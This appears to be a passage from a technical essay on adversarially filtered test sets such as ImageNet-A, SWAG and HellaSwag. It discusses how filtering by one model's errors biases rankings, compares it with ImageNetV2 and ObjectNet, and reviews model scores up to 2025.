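
ImageNet-A exists in only one version, filtered with ResNet-50, so it cannot show what the results would be with another filter model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied the filter model on language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models to filter the test items of four datasets, then tested all 18 models on every filtered version. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

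They used a version of AFLite modified to filter the test items without training on them. Each filter model was a copy of a model under test, trained on only a small part of the training data, while the models under test were fully trained. A model therefore didn't automatically score zero on the set its own copy had filtered, whereas ResNet-50 does on ImageNet-A.

Even so, no model rose in the ranking when its own copy was the filter. All fell several places except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

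Part of this instability may be ordinary noise. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test items, but strong filters left all 18 between about 35% and 45%, slightly above chance. When scores are that close, a few items can change the order. Phang and colleagues accept that a harder test should cause some reshuffling. But noise would move models up as often as down, so it cannot explain why models consistently dropped when the items were filtered using copies of themselves.

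People also disagreed about the items left after filtering. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and they agreed less on the items left by stronger filter models. As with the wrong labels in Guo's replay, a stronger filter model leaves a larger share of questionable items, and the ranking depends on them.

Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty in ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a particular model and saw at once whether they had succeeded. Most models performed at chance on the second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, the target in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. Its score reflects how the writers chose the items more than how well the model understands sentences. The researchers recommend testing many different models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to select its items.

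### SWAG and HellaSwag

The best-known filtered test that quickly became easy also comes from language research. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible endings. Typically, one ending is the real caption and a language model wrote the other three.

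Here the filter replaced wrong answers instead of discarding whole questions. The researchers generated 1,023 false endings for each scene and trained a group of simple classifiers to tell real endings from false ones by superficial features such as length and word choice. They replaced the false endings that the classifiers recognised with ones that fooled them, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance.

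At publication in August 2018, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 85% for an expert and 88% for the majority vote of five online workers. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported 86.3% for its larger model. Taori and colleagues compare this improvement with the quick progress on ImageNet-A after ResNet-50, and conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for an existing class of models.

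A follow-up suggests a more specific explanation for SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on SWAG with the start of each scene removed. Its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%, so it could usually pick the real ending without seeing what came before. With the words of each ending shuffled as well, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model in the SWAG paper scored on the intact questions. The machine-written endings evidently had a recognisable style that the filter's simple classifiers had missed but BERT could learn from the training questions. The SWAG paper had warned that subtle artefacts of this kind probably remained.

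The follow-up also tried BERT as the filter. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on false endings from SWAG's original language model, because those endings were too easy to recognise. Its accuracy fell below 30% on endings from a better language model, OpenAI's GPT. The researchers used the GPT endings to build a new dataset, HellaSwag, on which people scored 95.6%.

A filter model doesn't always score lowest on the data it filtered. BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag, yet it scored highest of all the models tested, at 47.3%, ahead of GPT at 41.7%. The best model from the SWAG paper dropped from 59% to 33%. The formula doesn't apply to HellaSwag because it assumes a fixed filter model, and the researchers retrained BERT in each round of filtering, then trained it again on the finished questions before testing it. They also had people replace false endings that seemed realistic,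 which raised BERT's score. ImageNet-A's filter networks were fixed, so they score zero on its images.

### What low scores on other models prove

Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the charge that ImageNet-A is hard only because of how they selected its images. They point out that the images also fool models that had no part in the selection, including weaker and stronger convolutional networks and vision transformers, which use no convolutions. They take this as evidence that the models share weaknesses. They add that this result was not guaranteed, because BERT's errors on one filtered language dataset did not reliably carry over even to GPT-1, a weaker model.

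The formula supports the reply. If errors were independent, $g$ would score $a_g$ on the kept images, the same as on the whole pool. A lower score means that

$$\frac{a_g - q}{1 - a_h} < a_g, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad q > a_h\,a_g.$$

DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 are right or wrong on the same images more often than chance would produce. DenseNet-121 scores about 2% on ImageNet-A, so its errors must overlap heavily with those of ResNet-50 unless it would also have scored about 2% on the unfiltered pool. That is very unlikely, because the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs when a ResNet-50 recognised the dragonfly or came close, and a network of similar ability would be unlikely to fail on nearly all of them.

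Wrong labels may also cause some shared errors, since every good model should be marked wrong on a mislabelled photograph. But Guo's volunteer found wrong labels on about 10% of the ImageNet-A images that could be judged, far too few to explain a 98% failure rate.

The formula is much less helpful for working out how good a model is overall. Rearranged, it gives $a_g = q + s_g(1 - a_h)$. Since $q$ can be anything from zero to $a_h$, the score only narrows the model's accuracy on the pool to

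$$s_g(1 - a_h) \;\le\; a_g \;\le\; a_h + s_g(1 - a_h).$$

If the filter model is 90% accurate on the pool, another model that scores 2% on the selected images could have any pool accuracy from 0.2% to 90.2%. The upper limit shows that this model is at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the filter model, but the lower limit is almost useless. With a score of 50%, the range would be 5% to 95%.

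A model that beats another on ImageNet-A gets more of these selected photographs right, but it could still be worse on the pool they came from. To find out, researchers would need to test both models on the photographs the filter removed, which for dragonflies means 72,488 of the 81,413 downloads. A labelled random sample of those would be enough to estimate $q$.

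## How selected images differ from uniformly sampled and newly collected test sets

A random sample is useful because its results carry over to the collection it came from. If a classifier labels a share $\hat{a}$ of $n$ randomly drawn photographs correctly, then $\hat{a}$ estimates its accuracy on the whole source, with a 95% margin of error of about

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}}.$$

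*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports 78.3% accuracy on the 50,000 validation images for ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.783 \times 0.217 / 50{,}000}$, or 0.36 percentage points, so the network's accuracy on pictures gathered the same way should lie between 77.9% and 78.7%. With only 1,000 images, the margin would be 2.6 points.

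The formula also gives a small margin for ImageNet-A. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17% on the 7,500 photographs, plus or minus 0.33 points. But this score estimates a different quantity. For a tested model $g$ and a filter model $h$, the two kinds of set estimate

$$P(g \text{ right}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(g \text{ right} \mid h \text{ wrong, reviewer approves}).$$

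The margin covers chance variation in which photographs ended up in the set. It does not cover how $g$ would perform without the conditions after the bar. Even with those conditions, the estimate is approximate, because the students chose photographs by eye from a shortlist that limited the number of photographs for each type of confusion.

### New sources and selection by error

ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites than the validation set's, and they were selected based on a classifier's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the overall difference between the two sets with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs two sets of images through a neural network, summarises each set's features by their averages and covariances, and computes the distance between the summaries. The FID was 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set, compared with about 0.99 between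 ImageNet's validation and test sets.

The second number is large, but it compares only the start and end of the process, so we can't tell how much of it comes from each of the two changes. Photographs from iNaturalist would probably be some distance from ImageNet even before any filtering. FID also measures appearance, not difficulty, so easy pictures in an unfamiliar style could be just as far away. Smaller sets tend to give larger distances too, and ImageNet-A is less than a sixth the size of the validation set.

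Separating the changes would take a control: a random sample from the same candidate pool, which the same reviewers check by the same rules but no classifier filters. Write $A_{\text{val}}$, $A_{\text{pool}}$ and $A_{\text{sel}}$ for a model's accuracy on ordinary validation images of the 200 classes, on the control sample and on ImageNet-A. Then

$$A_{\text{val}} - A_{\text{sel}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{val}} - A_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{new sources}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{selection}}.$$

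For DenseNet-121, the left side is about 90 points. Nobody appears to have published the middle quantity, $A_{\text{pool}}$, for any model. Phang and colleagues had the equivalent for their language datasets because they first ranked every model on the unfiltered items, so they could attribute the changes in ranking to the filter.

For images, the closest substitute is the share of photographs that the filter removed. In Guo's replay on ImageNet's own pictures, the filter removed 97.7%. It removed 89.0% of the iNaturalist dragonflies, and it would remove none of ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that passed it. On this measure, the new source accounts for about 9 points and selection for the other 89. This split is crude because it rests on a single class, but that class would have to be very unrepresentative for selection not to account for most of the difference.

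The control sample would need the same human review because cleaning a dataset can change its difficulty. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of computer-generated pictures, compared two automatic ways to discard pictures that no longer showed the intended object. The one based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also discarded more of the valid but hard pictures, so ResNet-50's measured drop in accuracy was smaller.

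### ImageNetV2

Two well-known test sets show how far accuracy falls on new photographs chosen without using a classifier. Recht and colleagues built the first, ImageNetV2, by repeating the procedure behind the original validation set as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and showed them to online workers in grids of 48, with the original instructions. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The team estimated the distribution of selection frequencies for each class in the original validation set, then drew ten new images per class to match it, for a total of 10,000.

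Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test set. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The margin of error on the new set is 0.9 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

A natural suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original validation images. If so, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Across models from 21% to 83% accuracy, the scores followed the line

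$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2,$$

in percent, so each point gained on the original images came with 1.11 points on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed. A form of tuning that cost every model the same amount would escape this test, as they acknowledge, but they thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

They supported this by drawing two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr images:

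| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the validation set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team removed incorrectly labelled images from all three sets, yet accuracy still varied by 14 points between them. Accuracy varied about as much among all the convolutional networks they tested that were better than AlexNet. Human selection alone can therefore change accuracy as much as several years of progress in model design.

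### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately changed the photographs much more. They paid people to photograph objects at home with randomly assigned backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. The set has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. On those 113, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

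Part of that drop comes from clutter. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 relevant images and showed classifiers only the boxed regions. This raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own runs on the full images. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Classifiers still did far worse than on ImageNet, but some of the remaining gap comes from images that Borji found people also struggle to recognise, of which there were many.

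Barbu and colleagues used no model to choose ObjectNet's images, yet accuracy dropped about half as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet-A. They also recorded the background, rotation and viewpoint of each photograph, which makes the drop easier to interpret because they can compare accuracy across these conditions. However, the range of subjects is narrow because people can only photograph things they have at home and can move, which excludes subjects such as alligators.

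### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary images will usually be more accurate on shifted ones too, so higher shifted accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model handles the shift better. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5.

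Their measure, effective robustness, asks how a model's shifted accuracy compares with what its standard accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the standard and shifted accuracies of model $f$, and $\beta$ is the trend among ordinary models. If $\beta$ were the ImageNetV2 line above, the expected shifted accuracy would be 68.6% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 79.7% for one with 90%. Model A would then have an effective robustness of +6.4 points, and model B would have −3.7 points.

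A high $\rho$ does not guarantee a useful model, since a training method could raise $\rho$ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a model. In their test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist tiny computed perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 points, meaning that they were on average less accurate on the shifted frames than a model with ordinary training.

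A model's accuracy on the standard ImageNet validation set predicts its accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet very well. Taori and colleagues rescaled the accuracies of 78 ordinary models and fitted a trend for each test set. The trends explained essentially all of the variation on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Few models rose above the trend. Among highly accurate models, the most robust on ImageNetV2 scored only 2.1 percentage points above it, and that model was trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000.

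Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such regular trends could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

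$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right).$$

Rescaling accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}$ makes it a linear function of $s$ on every such test set. The rescaled accuracies on any two sets therefore also lie on a line, and a harder set lowers every score without changing the order. This is presented as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The derivation requires an image's difficulty to be the same for all classifiers, and choosing images by one network's errors breaks that condition. When test accuracy is plotted against ImageNet validation accuracy, the trend for ImageNet-A bends sharply at ResNet-50, while ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet each follow a single trend. The filtering therefore lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A and also changed how it relates to validation accuracy.

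### How noisy ratings made ImageNetV2 harder

ImageNetV2 also has a selection problem, even though no classifier was used to choose its images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traces it to the small number of workers who rated each image.

They explain it with coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads each time, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but if someone flips them again, about half the flips will come up tails.

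Most of the Flickr candidates had lower true selection frequencies than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a quality check. A Flickr image picked by seven or eight workers out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same rating to be a mediocre image rated too highly by chance. As a result, matching the two sets on observed ratings filled ImageNetV2 with images that were less recognisable than ImageNet's.

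In a simplified version, Engstrom and colleagues describe the pool's true frequencies by a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and ImageNet's by one with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$. With $n$ workers per image, matching produces the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and there are $n = 10$ workers, the result is 71% the intended distribution and 29% the unselected pool. With 40 workers, the intended distribution's share would rise to 91%, but no finite number of workers removes the bias entirely.

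The researchers then had 40 new workers rate each image. In the original ratings, ImageNetV2 had a slightly higher selection frequency than the validation set, at 73% against 71%. In the new ratings, it had a lower one, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Both figures probably rose because the new task had stricter requirements for workers. To rule out the change of set-up as the cause of the gap, the researchers also matched images using five workers' answers from the original ratings, then checked the result against the remaining workers' answers. The five workers' answers had overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

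Finally, they estimated what accuracy would have been with properly matched images. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new ratings cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings are still noisy, so they corrected for the remaining bias in two ways, which gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. They prefer the 3.6-point estimate, which has an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way and depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. By all three estimates, at least half of the original drop came from the way the images were matched.

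The rest may reflect a change in photographic style. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) compared ImageNet and ImageNetV2 automatically and found more Instagram-style photographs in ImageNetV2. Some ImageNetV2 images date from 2012 to 2014, later than any in ImageNet. The link between style and accuracy is a conjecture, and a difference in style need not make images harder to classify.

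Filtering by a classifier's errors can go wrong in the same way if one mistake is enough to keep an image. ImageNet-A requires twenty wrong predictions, which makes it less likely that an image is kept by chance. However, these predictions are far from independent, because they come from two similar networks classifying the same photograph.

### Trivial and impossible images

Images in the validation set also vary widely in difficulty. Meding and colleagues call an image "trivial" if all the models they compare get it right and "impossible" if all get it wrong. For the 11 very different models mentioned earlier, they allowed one exception per image. By this rule, 46.0% of validation images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. If 11 models with 70% accuracy made errors independently on equally difficult images, only about 11% would be trivial by the same rule, and almost none would be impossible.

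Wrong labels explain only a small part of the impossible group. Volunteers with no experience of machine learning, when shown one trivial and one impossible image, correctly chose which was easier for a network 81.4% of the time. The categories still depend on the models tested, and a more accurate classifier might correctly classify many of the images that these 11 got wrong.

In a comparison of two such models on a uniform sample, only the remaining 42.5% of the images can make much difference. Suppose the models score 76% and 78%. Both get nearly all the trivial images right and nearly all the impossible ones wrong, so on the images in between they score about $(76 - 46)/0.425 = 71\%$ and $(78 - 46)/0.425 = 75\%$, which widens the gap from two points to nearly five. Dropping the trivial and impossible images does not make the comparison more certain, because the difference between the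 models comes from the same images either way. It does save effort, which matters most when people have to inspect every image.

Meding and colleagues argue that the easiest and hardest images hide real differences between models, because error consistency drops sharply without them. Some of that drop is automatic, because removing images on which every network agrees removes only agreements. For two networks with 69% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.7, removing the 62.5% of images on which all 13 ResNet-18 variants agreed automatically lowers error consistency to about 0.31. Low consistency on the remaining images is therefore weaker evidence of different decision rules than it looks.

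Selecting one model's errors is a poor way to find images that can separate models. If a filter model has 76% accuracy, and we again ignore the exceptions, its errors make up 24% of the validation set, with 11.5 points from impossible images and 12.5 points from those in between. Selecting these errors removes the trivial images, but the share of images that can separate models rises only from 42.5% to 52%, while the share of impossible images rises from 11.5% to 48%. Meding and colleagues instead recommend training several models and removing both the trivial and the impossible images. One model's errors are better suited to studying failures that many models share, because they include about four times as many of these failures per hundred images as the full validation set.

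Image difficulty can also be measured without a classifier. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* proposes minimum viewing time, based on how long an image must be flashed before people can name the object in it. A test set chosen this way would not put one model at a disadvantage because its errors were used to select the images.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Models with higher standard accuracy usually also do better on shifted test sets, but an average over many images can hide a group on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in several shifted test sets. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and looked for the set of images on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with standard accuracy. They then tested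 the correlation on models that had not been used to select the images.

One dataset contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its test images come from a location absent from training. Over the whole test set, the correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.89. On a selected group of 1,000 images, about 16% of the set, it was −0.77. The selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or infrared scenes, while those left out looked more like the training data, such as a bobcat centered in the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays, a selection of 55,000 images, roughly three quarters of the test set, had a correlation of −0.60. In a dataset of sketches, only a small group showed a negative trend.

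Salaudeen and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets kept the positive trend, but the images that models misclassified most often showed only a weak correlation, close to zero. Choosing images by how often models misclassify them is a poor way to find those on which a shortcut misleads the better models, because it also selects mislabeled images and images that are hard for every model.

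The steady trends on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are less reassuring than they seem because they describe averages over whole test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* criticizes popular benchmarks with such trends more broadly, because they lack the shifts that would make a model's shortcuts lower its accuracy. ImageNet-A is hard, but that alone does not mean it supplies those shifts. Above ResNet-50's level, models that do better on ordinary photographs also do much better on ImageNet-A, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues found the opposite in their selected groups. Showing that a shortcut caused a particular error requires evidence from the photographs themselves.

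## Which models fail on ImageNet-A, and how scores have changed since 2019

Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested 27 networks on ImageNet-A, most scored below 7% and the best reached 28.2%. By 2025, several models had passed 90%, most of them after training on billions of images from the web.

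### Networks trained on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues first compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Each version chose among the 200 classes.

| Change to the training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17% |
| Pre-training on Places365, a set of scene photographs | 1.56% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | 2.30% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
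| Cutout | 4.4% |
| MoEx | 5.5% |
| Mixup | 6.6% |
| CutMix | 7.3% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small computed perturbations, slightly lowered accuracy on these unaltered photographs. Style transfer repaints the training images with textures from artworks so that the network relies less on texture. It greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted images but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. The augmentations that helped most combine two training images, such as Mixup, which blends them, and CutMix, which pastes part of one into the other. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet-1K, added 9.24 points.

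The researchers also fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per class, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its top-1 accuracy stayed below 2%. The right class was among its top five guesses less than 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. This result fits better with many unrelated kinds of failure than with one simple difference, such as the style of iNaturalist photographs, because a few thousand examples should have helped with a single difference. The limit on repeated confusions was meant to produce this variety. A much larger collection of hard photographs might still help, since 30 per class is far fewer than the roughly 1,280 in ImageNet's training set.

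Changing the architecture helped more than most changes to the training. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 6.05%. Res2Net-50, which processes features at several scales within each block, scored 14.59%, and Res2Net-152 scored 22.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, scored highest at 28.2%. Its training included Mixup, so the architecture may not explain all of the improvement.

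Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising way to improve robustness. However, ImageNet-A includes only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, which exaggerates such gains. Taori and colleagues found that, for models more accurate than ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises by at least 8 points for each point gained on ordinary photographs. At that rate, Res2Net-50's 12.4-point gain over ResNet-50 would require an improvement of only about 1.6 points on ordinary photographs, and DeiT-base's 26-point gain would require just over 3.

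Progress on the companion set, ImageNet-O, was slower. The test mixed 2,000 pictures of unfamiliar objects with 10,000 ordinary ones and measured how well a model's low confidence identified the unfamiliar ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.7% for random guessing and 100% for perfect detection. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

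The largest jump came in 2021 with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned from 400 million images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it computes a similarity $S(i, t)$ between any image $i$ and any text $t$. In training, it receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions and learns to match them. For image $i_k$ with caption $t_k$, training reduces

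$$-\log \frac{e^{S(i_k,\, t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S(i_k,\, t_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. A second term does the same for finding the right image for each caption.

In zero-shot classification, a model compares a photograph with a written caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and picks the class whose caption is most similar. The method is called zero-shot because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

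CLIP's largest version and a ResNet trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on ImageNet-A, CLIP scored about 77% and the ResNet under 3%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had previously predicted ImageNet-A scores well, but it predicted them poorly for models like CLIP.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered several possible causes, including the captions, the amount of data and the training objective. They concluded that the main cause was the greater diversity of the training images.

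Models that learn from web images can still differ widely on ImageNet-A. SigLIP-B, trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, also scores 76.2% on ordinary photographs but only 45.1% on ImageNet-A. It has a smaller image network than the largest CLIP and takes in fewer pixels, and either difference could affect its accuracy on photographs with small objects.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed how a standard CLIP-style model was trained while keeping the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Doubling the batch size, so that each image is compared with more wrong captions, added 0.6 points on ordinary photographs and 1.1 points to an average over six test sets, which include ImageNet-A and the ordinary validation set. Finishing the training at a higher resolution added 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively. Together with three other changes, these added about 2 points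 on ordinary photographs and 5 to the average. Diverse data may make high scores possible, but the training method also affects how much a model gains from it.

### Scores in 2025

Recent papers mostly report zero-shot or linear-probe scores, which are not directly comparable with each other or with scores from fine-tuned models. For a linear probe, researchers keep the pre-trained network fixed and train a single linear layer on ImageNet's labelled images to predict classes from the network's features. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with the ImageNet-21K model that scored 11.41%.

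The zero-shot scores below come from Bolya and colleagues, and the linear-probe scores come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). "Ordinary" means the ImageNet validation set with all 1,000 classes.

| Model | Zero-shot, ordinary | Zero-shot, ImageNet-A | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G (Perception Encoder) | 85.4% | 92.6% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
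| SigLIP 2 g | 85.0% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | 83.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 90.2% | – | – |
| DINOv3 | – | – | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| Franca | – | – | 84.8% | 56.5% |

Neither paper's results table gives the number of classes that models chose among on ImageNet-A. Restricting a model to the dataset's 200 classes cannot lower its accuracy, because removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

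For the three models with both kinds of score, the linear probe scored 4 points higher than zero-shot classification on ordinary photographs and 4 to 7 points lower on ImageNet-A. A plausible explanation is that the linear layer learns patterns that hold in ImageNet's training images but not in ImageNet-A. For PEcore G, both papers used the same image resolution, so resolution cannot explain the difference. The number of classes could explain it if the zero-shot models chose among 200 classes and the linear probes among 1,000.

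A model can do well on ImageNet-A without training on captions, as DINOv3 did. It learned its features from images alone, mostly public Instagram posts, although Siméoni and colleagues also included ImageNet's images in its training data. Franca also learned without captions, but from openly available datasets. It scored 2.5 points below DINOv2 on ordinary photographs and 25 points below it on ImageNet-A.

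Training on video also seems to help. Further training of PEcore G on additional images and 22 million captioned videos raised its ImageNet-A score from 91.2% to 92.6%, but raised its score on ordinary photographs by only 0.2 points.

### Robustness, an outdated filter or familiar photographs

ObjectNet's images were not selected for fooling a classifier, so it helps check whether these gains extend beyond ImageNet-A. The classifiers of 2019 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but PEcore G scores 88.2% zero-shot on the classes the two datasets share. Models have therefore become much better at recognising objects in unusual settings, and the gains on ImageNet-A are not just a side effect of its filter.

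But the filter does exaggerate them. In 2019, ImageNet-A was much harder than ObjectNet. In the linear-probe results, all 12 recent models with scores on both sets do better on ImageNet-A, by 2 to 15 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different classes. Still, one would expect this reversal if many of the photographs were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and similar networks, whose errors the newer models no longer share.

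The best scores are also close to the limit set by wrong labels. Guo's volunteer judged 10% of the labels to be wrong. If that is right, a model that always named the correct object would score about 90%. PEcore G may score 92.6% because fewer labels are wrong, which the estimate's confidence interval of 5% to 16% allows, or because the model sometimes reproduces a wrong label. A difference of a point or two between the best models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

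Some of the photographs may also have been in the training data. ImageNet-A's images came from public websites, and a caption beside a Flickr photograph could name the object in it. Suppose a share $d$ of the test photographs was in a model's training data, the model gets all of those right, and it gets a share $s$ of the others right. Its measured score is then

$$d + (1 - d)\,s.$$

A model with a true score of 50% would reach 92.6% only if 85% of the test photographs were familiar. An overlap that large seems unlikely, so familiar photographs probably don't explain most of the rise since 2019. A small overlap could still change the order of the leading models. If 10% of the photographs were familiar, a measured 92.6% would correspond to 91.8% on the rest. Researchers could measure the effect of overlap by searching each training set for copies of the test photographs and scoring the models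 on the rest.

### Multimodal language models as classifiers

Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o, accept images as well as text and answer in words. Their ImageNet-A scores are harder to find. In the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 agreed with both SigLIP2-g and the official label on about 3,017 photographs, so its ImageNet-A score must be at least 40%. It could be much higher, because this count leaves out every photograph that GPT-5.4 got right and SigLIP2-g did not.

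*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs depend heavily on how researchers turn a model's written answer into a class. The study tested five models on 31,250 validation images. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it was given a list of all 1,000 classes and had to match one exactly, but 62.0% when it could name the object freely and the researchers matched its answer to the class name closest in meaning. Multiple-choice questions with four options gave higher scores, though replacing random wrong options with easily confused classes lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%.

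GPT-4o did best of the five, with 76.4%, compared with 90.1% for EVA-02, a conventional classifier. On corrected labels, the scores were 82.4% and 90.0%, which nearly halves the gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Even for newer models, a four-option score on ImageNet-A would not be comparable with the scores in the table above.

### NaturalBench

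*NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of natural adversarial images to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its test items consist of unmodified photographs and questions that people find easy but models often get wrong.

They started from photographs with human-written captions and looked for pairs that CLIP-style models mix up. For two images $i_0, i_1$ with captions $t_0, t_1$, a model matches the pair correctly if

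$$\min\{S(i_0, t_0),\, S(i_1, t_1)\} > \max\{S(i_0, t_1),\, S(i_1, t_0)\},$$

so that both correct matches have higher similarity than both wrong ones. The researchers kept pairs that fail this test, which are usually similar in appearance and meaning. They gave both captions to ChatGPT and asked for two questions, one with the answer "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and one with the answers reversed. Two people then answered each question for each image, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. They rejected "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", for instance, because the answer was "yes" for both images. The main English set has 7,600 combinations of image and question.

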